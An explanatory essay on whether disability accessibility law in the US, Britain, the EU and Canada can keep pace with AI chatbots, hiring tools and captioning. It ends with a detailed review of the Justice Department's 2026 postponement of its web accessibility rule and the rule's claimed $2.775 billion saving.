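# Whether law can keep pace with AI in disability access, and how regulators have responded

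## What accessibility law requires and where AI meets it

Accessibility law is the part of disability rights law that governs whether disabled people can use buildings, services, products and information, with assistive technology where they need it. One such technology is the screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud for blind users. Legislatures passed the main statutes between 1973 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Companies and governments now use AI to answer customers, sort job applicants and caption speech. People often claim that the law cannot keep up because technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Scholars call this the pacing problem.

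Accessibility rules take two forms. The first is a general duty, which is broad and names no particular technology. An example is the ban on disability discrimination in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main American disability rights statute. The government guide *Introduction to the Americans with Disabilities Act* gives the example of a fitness center, which may not exclude a wheelchair user from a workout class because they cannot do all the exercises in the same way. The center has to work out for itself what equal treatment means there, and if the customer disagrees, an agency or a court decides.

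A technical standard is a list of testable requirements. The ADA has technical standards for buildings, which the Department of Justice's fact sheet *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024) uses as an example. They specify how wide a door must be or how steep a ramp can be, so a builder can check a doorway with a tape measure before anyone complains.

A technical standard and the general duty to communicate effectively can apply to the same content, and the general duty remains even where the standard makes an exception. Under the U.S. Justice Department's rule for state and local government websites, a video in a city's archive section usually does not have to meet the technical standard. If a deaf resident asks for that video, the city still owes them effective communication, which it might provide by adding captions and sending a copy.

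For anything digital, most laws use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), developed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* explains that the current version has thirteen guidelines under four principles, which say that content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria that a tester can check, such as whether an image has a text description that a screen reader can read aloud. The criteria are divided into three levels. A is the minimum, AA is the level that laws usually pick, and AAA is the strictest. Version 2.0 dates from December 2008, 2.1 from June 2018 and 2.2 from October 2023. Version 2.1 added seventeen criteria and 2.2 added nine more. The old ones stayed the same apart from one that W3C now treats as obsolete, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. "WCAG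 2.1 AA" means all the A and AA criteria in the 2018 version. WCAG 3 will have a different structure and a broader scope, but in September 2026 W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* still described it as an incomplete draft, a few years from completion.

### Reasonable accommodation

Treating everyone identically can deny disabled people an equal chance, as when a deaf applicant gets the same spoken interview as everyone else. Most disability laws therefore require reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to a job, process or service that lets a disabled person take part, unless the change is too burdensome. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats refusing reasonable accommodation as a form of discrimination.

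The U.S. Code's *Discrimination* section requires an employer to accommodate the "known" limitations of an applicant or employee unless the employer shows that doing so would impose an "undue hardship" on the business. The law protects people who can do the essential functions of the job with or without an accommodation, so an employer cannot call someone unqualified merely because that person needs one.

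British law calls the same thing a reasonable adjustment. Section 20 of the *Equality Act 2010* applies where a disabled person would otherwise be at a "substantial disadvantage". It can require an organization to change the way it does things, change physical features such as an entrance, or provide aids or services such as special software. The duty can arise before anyone asks. The government's notes to the Act describe a utility company that must consider how to make its bills and letters easier to read because it knows many of its customers have a sight impairment. An American employer, by contrast, owes an accommodation only for a limitation it knows about.

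### The main laws

Three of the ADA's five titles matter most here. Title I covers employers with 15 or more employees. It requires them to provide reasonable accommodation and forbids tests or criteria that screen out disabled people, unless these are related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability, but it may ask whether the applicant can do the work.

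Title II binds state and local governments of every size, in everything from schools and courts to voting. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 AA as Title II's technical standard for web content and mobile apps. Governments with a population of 50,000 or more must comply by April 26, 2027, and smaller governments and special districts by April 26, 2028.

Title III binds businesses and nonprofits that serve the public, such as restaurants, shops, private schools and doctors' offices. It has technical standards for buildings but none for websites, and courts disagree about whether a website falls under it at all, because the statute speaks of "places" of public accommodation. *Two Paths for Digital Disability Law*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, traces the split. In 2012 a federal district court let the National Association of the Deaf proceed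 with a suit against Netflix over missing captions, on the reasoning that Congress meant the ADA to adapt to new technology. In 2021 an appellate court ruled against a blind customer of the grocery chain Winn-Dixie whose screen reader did not work with its website, because in the court's view the ADA covered only physical places. (The court later withdrew that opinion because the case had become moot.)

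Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which is older than the ADA, bans disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal funds, including many of the state and local programs that Title II also covers. Section 508 applies to technology that federal agencies develop, buy, maintain or use. The U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes the standards, lists websites, software, office copiers and information kiosks among the examples. Agencies must give disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's, unless that would put an undue burden on the agency. The board issued the original standards in December 2000 and replaced them in January 2017 with a version that uses WCAG 2.0.

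The Equality Act 2010 covers England, Wales and Scotland. Its duty to make adjustments applies to services and public functions, premises, work, education and associations. Section 20 requires organizations to take reasonable steps to provide information in an accessible format, but it doesn't specify a technical standard. Separate regulations for public sector websites use WCAG 2.2, according to AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026).

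The European Accessibility Act, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), resembles product safety law more than civil rights law. It covers a closed list of products and services, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, e-readers, consumer banking, online shopping and parts of passenger transport. It applies to products placed on the market and services provided to consumers after June 28, 2025. Manufacturers must assess their own products against the requirements and put the CE mark on those that pass. Service firms with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. The directive states its requirements as general objectives, which leaves companies some choice of method. Most organizations use EN 301 549, a European technical standard for digital products and services that currently uses WCAG 2.1.

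The Accessible Canada Act came into force in 2019 and aims for a barrier-free Canada by 2040. It binds bodies under federal authority, such as government departments, banks and telecommunications companies. The *Regulations Amending the Accessible Canada Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) add digital rules that adopt the Canadian edition of EN 301 549 "as amended from time to time", so a new edition of the standard takes legal effect without a new regulation. New and updated web pages must comply by December 5, 2027 for federal public bodies and by December 5, 2028 for federally regulated businesses with 100 or more employees, according to the Government of Canada's *Summary of the changes to the Accessible Canada Regulations about Digital Accessibility*. Penalties range from $250 to $75,000.

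Article 9 of the UN Convention, adopted in 2006, obliges states to take appropriate measures so that disabled people have access, on an equal basis with others, to buildings, transport, and information and communications, including digital technologies. It puts no direct duty on companies. The EU and all its member states have joined the convention, as have Britain and Canada, but the United States has not ratified it.

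| Law | Whom it binds | Technical standard for digital products |
|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title I | Employers with 15 or more employees | None |
| ADA, Title II | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1 AA for web content and mobile apps |
| ADA, Title III | Businesses and nonprofits that serve the public | None |
| Rehabilitation Act, Section 504 | Bodies that receive federal funds | None in the statute; agencies can add one by rule |
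| Rehabilitation Act, Section 508 | Federal agencies | Section 508 Standards, which use WCAG 2.0 |
| Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers, schools, public bodies and others in Great Britain | None in section 20; separate public sector rules use WCAG 2.2 |
| European Accessibility Act | Makers and sellers of listed products; providers of listed services | General requirements, which most organizations meet through EN 301 549 |
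| Accessible Canada Act | Federal bodies and federally regulated businesses | Canadian edition of EN 301 549 |
| UN Convention, Article 9 | States that have joined the treaty | None |

### Three places where AI meets these laws

AI-specific laws, most notably the EU AI Act, add their own duties. The older accessibility statutes already apply to AI in three situations.

Disabled people sometimes have little choice but to use an AI product. Suppose a county benefits office closes its phone line and puts a chatbot on its website, and a blind resident tries to renew food assistance through it. A screen reader works from the page's code. If the send button has no label in that code, the screen reader can announce only "button". If the code doesn't signal that the chatbot has replied, the resident hears nothing. Title II covers the county, and W3C lists AI web interfaces among the things to which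 WCAG applies, so a tester can check the chat window against the same criteria as any other page. The county is also responsible for a chatbot built by an outside company, because the Department of Justice counts an outside company's tools as the government's own content once the government puts them on its site.

In the best-known lawsuit of this kind, Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's because he could not add toppings or complete an order on its website with his screen reader. In 2019 a federal appellate court let the suit proceed because the online ordering system served Domino's physical restaurants. The court held that the ADA does not itself require WCAG 2.0, but that a judge could order a company to meet WCAG to remedy an inaccessible site. The legal questions would have been much the same if Domino's had taken orders through a chatbot.

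AI adds one barrier that an order form does not have: its answers can be wrong, and a disabled user may have no way to check them. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a White House request for comments, gives the example of an AI that reports a bus stop in a photograph that has none. A sighted user would notice the error, but a blind user who relies on the description might go and look for the stop.

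In the second situation, the disabled person may never use the AI. A recruiter gives a pile of résumés to a language model and reads the ranking. In an experiment that Glazko and colleagues published in 2024, ChatGPT compared two versions of the same résumé, one of which included a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation that mentioned disability. ChatGPT usually picked the version without these items, although that version listed fewer achievements, and the strength of the preference varied with the disability. Newer models may behave differently. But an applicant who loses an interview this way has suffered what lawyers call a screen-out, in which a test or criterion rejects a disabled person who could do the job.

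Title I addresses that case without mentioning software. It forbids selection criteria that screen out disabled applicants, or tend to, unless business necessity justifies them. Buying the tool from a vendor is no defense, because the statute also prohibits contracts with other companies that have a discriminatory effect on an employer's applicants. Another provision requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested rather than an applicant's impaired sight, hands or speech. An automated interview that marked down slurred speech in candidates for a bookkeeping job would probably violate that provision. WCAG can be used to establish whether an applicant can operate the interview software, but it has no criterion for whether the score was fair, so only the general duty covers that question.

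In the last situation, an organization offers AI as the means of access. The notes to the *Equality Act 2010* describe the organizer of a large public conference who expects hearing-impaired delegates. She asks them what they need, then books sign language interpreters, an induction loop (which sends sound straight to hearing aids) and a palantypist, who types speech on a special keyboard as people talk. If she replaced the palantypist with automatic captions, whether she complied with section 20 would depend on whether deaf delegates were still at a substantial disadvantage and, if so, whether it would be reasonable to expect her to do more. Under American law, the test would be whether the captions amounted to effective communication.

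Whether automatic captions are an adequate substitute for a palantypist depends a good deal on their quality. *Two Paths for Digital Disability Law* reported significant concerns about their quality and accuracy. Speech recognition has improved since then, so this is probably less of a problem when one person speaks clearly into a microphone. It is more of a problem when people in the room speak several languages or a speaker's disability affects their speech. The *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* response notes that some captioning handles only one language at a time and that training data can lack such voices. Overlays, which are programs that companies add to a finished website on the promise of making it accessible automatically, raise the same question of whether the substitute is good enough. Automatic captions are also much cheaper than a palantypist,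 which matters to the organizer because section 20 normally bars passing the cost of an adjustment on to the disabled person.

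## The argument that law cannot keep pace, premise by premise

People who expect accessibility law to fail against AI usually appeal to the pacing problem. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes within months.
2. Statutes, rules and lawsuits take years.
3. Legal rules describe particular technologies, so they go out of date.
4. While the gap lasts, AI harms disabled people and they have no remedy.
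5. Therefore, regulation cannot keep pace with AI.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, changing the technology is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this partly to people who by then have an interest in keeping the technology going. If a software company leaves the labels off its chatbot's buttons, a programmer can add them in an afternoon before release. After two hundred counties have built the chatbot into their benefits systems, each has to test and install the fix, and some will argue about who pays.

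Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he wanted governments to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one of them, and prefer decisions they could correct later. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

Larry Downes, who writes about business and technology, gave the argument its slogan. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog that opposes most internet regulation, quotes it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed this gap because he liked what innovators did before the law caught up. But he also saw a problem for users. In a talk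 on his book *The Laws of Disruption*, he described people who post music and add phone applications without being sure whether this is legal.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, popularized the term "pacing problem" in a book he co-edited in 2011. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology is speeding up while law, if anything, is slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies struggle to finish rules, and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others get no real oversight. The claim about law doesn't depend on the pace of technology, since a gridlocked legislature would be slow to act even if technology stood still.

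The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) argues in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the picture of a race is misleading because it treats "law" and "technology" as two things with measurable progress. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause no legal trouble. Trouble comes when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. Lawmakers may then need a special law for the new conduct, or find that existing rules are unclear, cover too much or too little, or rest on a premise that is no longer true.

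If that is right, AI as such is the wrong thing to regulate, or at least the wrong place to start. "AI" covers a county's chatbot, a résumé ranker and a captioning program, which have little in common legally. It makes more sense to ask what people now use each one for and whether a rule already covers that use.

### Premise 1: AI changes within months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about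 tenfold in a year. If an agency took three years to write a rule, the horizon would grow roughly a thousandfold in the meantime at that rate.

Some dispute how well this describes ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure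 and 41 times Google's. Even if Naam is right, AI is improving much faster than agencies write rules.

However, most accessibility rules don't depend on how capable a model is. An unlabeled send button in a chat window is the same fault whichever model is behind it. The speed of AI development matters more when the barrier is the model's own behavior, as when it misdescribes a photograph or ranks a résumé. A new model may behave differently, so regulators can soon learn very little from a test of the old one.

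AI may also let people produce ordinary barriers faster. WebAIM, an accessibility organization, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) reports that the scan found WCAG failures on 95.9% of them in 2024, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% again in 2026. Gullo writes that many practitioners blame "vibe coding", in which someone asks an AI for a web page and publishes whatever comes out. This is plausible, since models learn from a web that is mostly inaccessible. But the only evidence is timing, and the failure rate was just as high in 2024. The scan also counts only WCAG failures, so a written criterion already covers each one.

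### Premise 2: statutes, rules and lawsuits take years

Making new law is slow. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, describes how federal rulemaking has become slower as it has accumulated cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments and White House reviews, which American lawyers call ossification. Agency lawyers also review each draft in anticipation of a lawsuit and can veto parts they think are unlawful. The Justice Department's web accessibility rule took from 2010 to 2024.

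Lawsuits can be slow too. When a federal appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it called "an eternity in the computer industry". Dominguez Braswell (2025), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, writes in *Law at the speed of innovation* that courts have backlogs and that judges are generalists who cannot study every new technology that comes before them. The judge suggests a specialized AI tribunal, perhaps modeled on the commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations. It could decide cases when both sides agreed to use it, or answer technical questions for ordinary courts. This is an argument for building faster institutions, which would be pointless if law were slow by nature.

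The premise also matters only where protection depends on new law. Title II of the ADA covers a chatbot on a county's website as soon as it launches. New law can sometimes be made quickly, too. An American agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take public comments afterwards. Canada's digital accessibility rules automatically adopt each new edition of their technical standard.

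Regulators sometimes delay deliberately. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes an "information problem" in which a regulator who acts at the first sign of an innovation may write a rule that covers too much or too little, or regulate something that soon disappears. The paper separates waiting for this reason from delays caused by the technology itself, the rulemaking process or the regulator. A rule that took ten years was therefore not necessarily delayed by technology.

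### Premise 3: rules describe particular technologies and go out of date

People write laws with a setting in mind. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, borrows the term "imagined regulatory scene" for that setting. If people start using technology in ways that change the setting, the law can stop working as intended even though its text is the same.

The ADA is a good example. In the podcast *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA* (Aboulafia, 2025), the law professor Blake Reid explained how Congress decided which businesses the act would cover. Covering "the whole world" would have been too vague to enforce, so Congress listed categories, such as places of recreation and service establishments, and gave examples like bowling alleys and restaurants. The first website went up about five months after the president signed the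 act, which is why courts split over whether websites count as places.

The usual reply is that broad duties still apply when technology changes. Congress banned screen-outs in Title I of the ADA in 1990, and the ban covers a language model that ranks résumés just as it covered a paper test. The court in the Netflix captioning case reasoned the same way.

Dickinson gives the general theory behind this reply, using speed limits as an example. A driver can obey a posted limit without thinking, but under a ban on "unreasonable" speed has to guess what a court would say. The posted limit has to be changed if cars or roads change, though, and the ban does not, so broad duties look much better when changing a rule takes years.

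Broadly worded laws are not enough on their own, because broad language can contain assumptions too. The ADA's ban on discrimination by businesses was meant to be general, but the word "place" still caused decades of litigation. Dickinson mentions the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to write in neutral terms. Home video recorders and digital streaming later produced disputes that Congress had not foreseen. Bennett Moses concludes that careful drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but does not guarantee fair treatment of later ones. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the law.

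A broad duty can also last for decades without anyone being sure what it requires. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, Nakata (2026) reviewed the month's digital accessibility rulings and found three of interest, none of which made new law. Nakata thinks they showed that the result of a web accessibility case depends on where the plaintiff files it. Such a duty gives little guidance to a shop owner with an inaccessible checkout page or to a customer who cannot use it.

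Precise standards do not always age quickly. Nearly all of WCAG's 2008 criteria still stand, probably because they describe what a user needs to be able to do rather than a product. But Cynthia Bennett, a research scientist at Google who spoke on the same podcast as Reid, said that the guidelines have "not yet caught up" with generative AI. A website developer can check a page before publishing it, but cannot know in advance how a model will respond to a prompt. Premise 3 is therefore partly true of WCAG, but more because generative AI is unpredictable than because it changes quickly.

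### The opposite worry: rules that come too early

Dickinson thinks that writing rules early is usually worse than writing them late. Early in a technology's life, lawmakers have to guess how it will develop. Established companies are best placed to help them guess, but also have the most to gain from rules that suit their own products. Because ossification makes rules hard to revise, a rule based on a bad guess can stay in force for a long time. Companies then build what the rule describes, and the early design becomes permanent.

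Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government and financial computers, and made it an offense to exceed "authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to essentially any machine connected to the internet. By then office workers used computers all day, and under a broad reading of the statute, an employee who checked social media against company policy was committing a federal crime. Lower courts disagreed for years until the Supreme Court rejected that reading six to three in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for personal reasons.

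Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had required every chatbot to have a text box of a certain size and a labeled send button. The rule would have helped many blind users at the time. It would not help a deaf customer whose bank moved to a voice agent, and the bank could point out that it had complied with the chatbot law.

Dickinson would instead apply existing general law, let courts extend it case by case, and allow new products by default until they demonstrably cause harm. Dickinson accepts some legislation, but thinks changes made in response to technology should be rare, modest and general. In disability law, this approach favors using the ADA against a biased hiring tool over passing a hiring-algorithm act. The ADA is a statute, but it is general in the way Dickinson recommends, since it is about how employers treat people.

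The computer fraud example doesn't fit the recommendation perfectly, however. Much of the trouble came from vague wording, which courts took decades to sort out. Waiting for harm is also a costly way to get accessible products. Building in keyboard access is much cheaper than adding it later, which is Collingridge's point about late control. Someone also has to notice the harm and prove it. That is harder for an applicant whom a model ranked last than for a wheelchair user facing a flight of stairs, because the applicant may only get a polite email.

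### Premise 4: disabled people are harmed without remedy

Reid gives a historical example of the harm a gap in the law can cause. Deaf people could enjoy silent movies as easily as anyone, and deaf actors worked in them. When sound arrived, the industry dropped those actors, and deaf audiences could no longer follow the films. Closed captioning was an attempt to restore some of the access they had lost. No accessibility law covered movies then, so deaf people had no legal remedy at all.

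Something similar is true of one harm Bennett describes. Generative AI can repeat false or demeaning stereotypes about disabled people, and a disabled person who never uses the product may still suffer if others believe its output. As Bennett understands them, laws like the ADA aim to give disabled people equal opportunities when they deal with something directly, so they may offer no protection against this harm.

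In most cases, though, a rule exists but doesn't help enough. Reid thinks AI exclusion is hard to organize against because it is hard to find and to explain to anyone else. Maitreya Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities gave the example of an applicant in the Workday litigation who applied for about a hundred jobs through the same hiring platform and was rejected for all of them, sometimes in the middle of the night. Title I already covers screen-outs, but it is difficult to show that one happened.

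Shah also complained that the Justice Department had spent years promising a regulation on digital accessibility, and that the one it adopted in 2024 covered only state and local governments. This complaint is about the government's failure to act on a technology it had known about for decades. Other barriers Shah mentioned would exist even without AI. Many disabled people have no internet access, and mammography machines are usually inaccessible to disabled patients.

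### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that law has often been late. To conclude that law cannot keep pace, one must also assume either that every change in AI requires new law or that every rule is useless by the time it arrives. The first assumption is false, because general duties and most WCAG criteria apply to products that nobody had thought of when those duties and criteria were written. Some rules do arrive too late to be useful, but the premises do not show that all of them do.

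Some writers on technology reject the conclusion that law cannot keep pace. Fairfield says it can, because law is itself a tool for regulating how people behave as their technology changes, but also thinks reform has to start now to keep the gap from widening. Technology Liberation Front calls the pacing problem real but warns against treating technology as irresistible. One of the three causes it names is that governments have become dysfunctional, which is unrelated to how fast technology improves.

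The accessibility experts on Aboulafia's podcast are somewhere in between. Reid says the law struggles to keep up, but attributes this to the choice between wording broad enough to last and wording specific enough to enforce. Asked what matters most, Reid names the political agency of disabled people. If that is right, faster rulemaking would not help much unless disabled people had more influence over the rules' content.

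### Five kinds of gap

"The law has not kept up" can describe at least five situations that call for different remedies. The speed of change in AI could cause any of them, but the evidence for that would differ in each.

| Gap | What it means | Accessibility example | What would point to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No rule covers the matter | The ADA has no technical standard for a shop's website | The matter arose only recently |
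| Out of date | A rule exists but no longer fits | Section 508 still uses WCAG 2.0, from 2008 | The rule worked until the technology changed |
| Hard to prove | A rule applies, but the person harmed cannot show a breach | A résumé ranker rejects an applicant who sees only a form email | The vendor replaced the model before anyone could test it |
| Postponed | Lawmakers have adopted a rule, but its compliance date is still ahead | The EU AI Act's accessibility duty for high-risk AI applies from December 2027 | The technology changed so much that the rule needed rewriting |
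| Unenforced | A rule is in force and a breach is provable, but nobody acts | A city's website fails a WCAG test and no agency follows up the complaint | Officials could not work out how the rule applied to a new product |

*Accessibility and the EU AI Act* (Swan, 2026) gives the date for the EU duty, and the Act is already in force. A single case can involve more than one gap. A blind applicant might face hiring software that no technical standard covers, and then be unable to prove that its score was unfair.

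One way to test whether the speed of AI explains a gap in the law is to imagine that AI development stopped tomorrow. Legislatures would have more time, and might eventually write missing rules and update old ones. A postponed rule would take effect on its date. But the rejected applicant would still have only the form email, and a complaint that no official had opened would still be unopened. If a gap would remain even after AI stopped changing, speed probably doesn't explain why it persists.

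Comparing how long disabled people wait for different rules would help test the pacing argument. If they wait about as long for rules on things that change slowly, such as websites or mammography machines, as for rules on AI, then something other than the speed of technological change is delaying the rules. Officials' stated reasons would also help. If an agency withdrew a draft because the products it described had disappeared, that would support the pacing argument, but a withdrawal because of cost, a change of administration or a staff shortage would not. Finally, if the rule as first proposed would still have worked when the final version came out, the agency could have adopted it years earlier, and changes in the technology do not explain the wait.

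## How long one rule took: the American web accessibility rule

The Justice Department's rule for state and local government websites is a good case for these tests because websites change slowly compared with AI models and the department gave its reasons at almost every stage. The rule adds a technical standard, WCAG 2.1 AA, to a duty that already existed. According to a court complaint by the National Federation of the Blind (2026), a membership organization of blind Americans, the department wrote to Senator Tom Harkin in September 1996 that governments covered by Title II of the ADA had to make their internet communications accessible. The department took nearly 28 more years to adopt a regulation that defined an accessible website.

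### From the first notice to the final rule

The dates below come from the Department of Justice's interim final rule, *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026).

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 2010 | Department publishes an advance notice | – |
| May 9, 2016 | Department publishes a supplement to the notice | 5 years 9 months |
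| December 26, 2017 | Department withdraws both | 1 year 7 months |
| August 4, 2023 | Department proposes a rule | 5 years 7 months |
| April 24, 2024 | Department adopts the final rule | Just under 9 months |
| April 20, 2026 | Department postpones compliance by a year | 4 days short of 2 years |
| April 26, 2027 | Governments of 50,000 or more people must comply | 1 year |
| April 26, 2028 | Smaller governments and special districts must comply | 1 year |

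In an advance notice, an agency asks for ideas before it proposes anything. The 2010 notice covered businesses as well as governments, suggested compliance dates between six months and two years after a final rule, and drew about 400 comments. In 2015 the department split the project in two. Its 2016 supplement dealt only with governments and suggested giving them two to three years to comply. One commenter wanted governments to comply immediately, while the City of Portland wanted ten years.

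In December 2017, during the first Trump administration, the department withdrew both documents, saying it was evaluating whether web accessibility regulations were "necessary and appropriate". It did not publish a proposal until August 2023, a gap of about two fifths of the time between the first notice and the final rule. In less than nine months, it then took about 345 comments, held three listening sessions and adopted a final rule with the compliance dates it had proposed. Neither party accounts for the whole delay, because almost six years had passed under the Obama administration before the supplement appeared.

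Changes in technology explain at most part of the wait. The 2016 supplement cited developments in technology and in the standards, but WCAG 2.0 was a year and a half old when the department published its first notice, and all of its criteria are still in the version the department eventually chose. A rule adopted in 2012 with WCAG 2.0 would have lacked only the criteria that W3C added in 2018, and it would still have required a county to label the buttons on its benefits form.

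### Why the department postponed it

The department issued the interim final rule four days before the larger governments were due to comply. It changed only two dates in the regulation.

The department's main reason was that governments lacked the staff and money to comply in time. In April 2025 the White House budget office had asked the public which regulations to cut. A group of higher education associations asked the department to delay the rule or explain it better, because preparing for it took a lot of staff time. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy wrote that the department had underestimated the cost to small governments and should exempt some of them or give them more time. A school association surveyed 60 of its members and found that many districts would probably have to hire people.

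The National Federation of the Blind replies that none of this was new. Many of the same higher education groups had raised the same burdens in 2023, and their 2025 letter said their institutions were preparing to comply. The only source the Office of Advocacy cited for its claim about costs was its own 2023 comment. The department had weighed these points before it adopted the rule, and estimated that compliance would cost governments less than one percent of their revenue on average. Even if the average cost is low, staffing is probably a real obstacle for the smallest governments, such as a township where the clerk runs the website. But governments with fewer than 50,000 people still had a year left to comply. The department had less evidence about the larger ones, which had four days left.

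The department also said that technology had fallen short of its expectations. Generative AI, it wrote, "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". A public university with twenty years of scanned physics handouts on its website, for example, could fix them cheaply if software could turn them into text and equations that a screen reader can read aloud. Otherwise someone has to do it by hand, which makes the staffing problem worse. A member of Congress had made much the same point about science and mathematics materials.

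The department listed "slow technological advancement" among its reasons for the delay. Technology had moved more slowly than the department expected, which is the reverse of the pacing problem.

The Federation disputes that the department had been expecting more from technology. It says the department did not count on any particular invention when it set the dates in 2024. Instead, the department had observed that more technology for making websites accessible was available than in 2010, which remains true however AI has developed since. The Federation seems to be right. The 2026 document quotes that observation but no earlier forecast that AI would do the repairs, and it cites no test of AI repair tools.

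The department also described AI as a source of new barriers. It said governments had been producing "substantial amounts" of content with generative AI, some of it potentially inaccessible, which exposed them to lawsuits. It cited a survey in which 60 percent of respondents said their counties used generative AI at least monthly, and a Northeastern University web page on image generators, which do not supply the text descriptions that screen readers need.

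The Federation thinks this is an argument for the rule. If a parks department posts an AI-made picture of its summer program, someone can write a sentence describing it, and in 2024 the Justice Department called this kind of fix "neither difficult nor especially costly". Waiting also adds to the inaccessible material. The rule exempts most PDFs and similar documents that a government posted before its compliance date, unless people need them to use a service, so moving that date back a year exempts another year's worth of documents.

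The department was also worried about lawsuits. Individuals can sue under Title II and win a court order and attorneys' fees, so a promise by the department not to enforce the rule for a while wouldn't prevent these suits. It added that foreign actors might bring or fund lawsuits to disrupt American governments, citing a 2019 case in which a federal court let a nonresident sue the town of Juno Beach, Florida, over its website based on plans to move there.

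A government can defend itself by showing that compliance would be an undue burden. But its head or a designee must first consider all available resources and write down the reasons, and the department thought that governments should spend the time fixing their websites. The Federation answers that a government must work out whether it has this defense before it starts, whatever the deadline. The delay also only postpones the risk of lawsuits to 2027, and a blind resident can already sue under the general duty.

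The department's complaint about links is weaker. The official page for WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time, and a banner on it labels the version outdated. The department concluded that governments lacked fair notice of what the law required. But the 2024 rule adopts the June 2018 text, which the department itself calls the "static 2018 version", and W3C will still be able to change the linked pages in April 2027. The department would have helped governments more by publishing a page of guidance telling them to ignore the banner than by giving them another year.

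Finally, the department said that schools and colleges might be confused because its 2023 proposal had exempted some course materials and the final rule did not. The Federation points out that the department did not name anyone who had been confused.

### Where the $2.775 billion comes from

The department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.775 billion over ten years. The calculation needs only two cost figures. Governments spend $16,949 million in the first year to make their content accessible, and $1,990 million in every later year to keep it that way. The department then discounts future spending by 7 percent a year, because money that a government can hold on to for longer is worth more to it. With both columns of costs in discounted millions of dollars, the comparison looks like this:

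| Year | Original dates | After the delay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,840 | 0 | −15,840 |
| 2 | 1,738 | 14,804 | +13,066 |
| 3 to 10 | 10,380 | 10,380 | 0 |
| Total | 27,959 | 25,185 | −2,775 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. The saving has two parts:

- **Paying later:** $16,949 million is worth $15,840 million today if governments spend it in year 1, and $14,804 million if they spend it in year 2. The difference is about $1,036 million.
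- **A year less of upkeep:** governments that make their websites accessible in year 2 instead of year 1 have nothing to maintain in year 2. That removes $1,990 million from the ten-year total, worth about $1,738 million today.

The department describes the second part incorrectly. Its text says that the upkeep for year 10, about $1,012 million, drops out, which would make the total saving only about $2,048 million. In its table, governments pay for upkeep in year 10 under either schedule, and the upkeep that drops out is for year 2.

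The $1,036 million doesn't reduce anyone's bill, since governments still pay the full $16,949 million a year later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, this part falls to about $479 million and the total to $2,355 million. The $1,738 million is a real saving, but it comes from governments not having accessible websites to maintain for a year, during which disabled residents go without them. The department said it was unable to quantify that loss.

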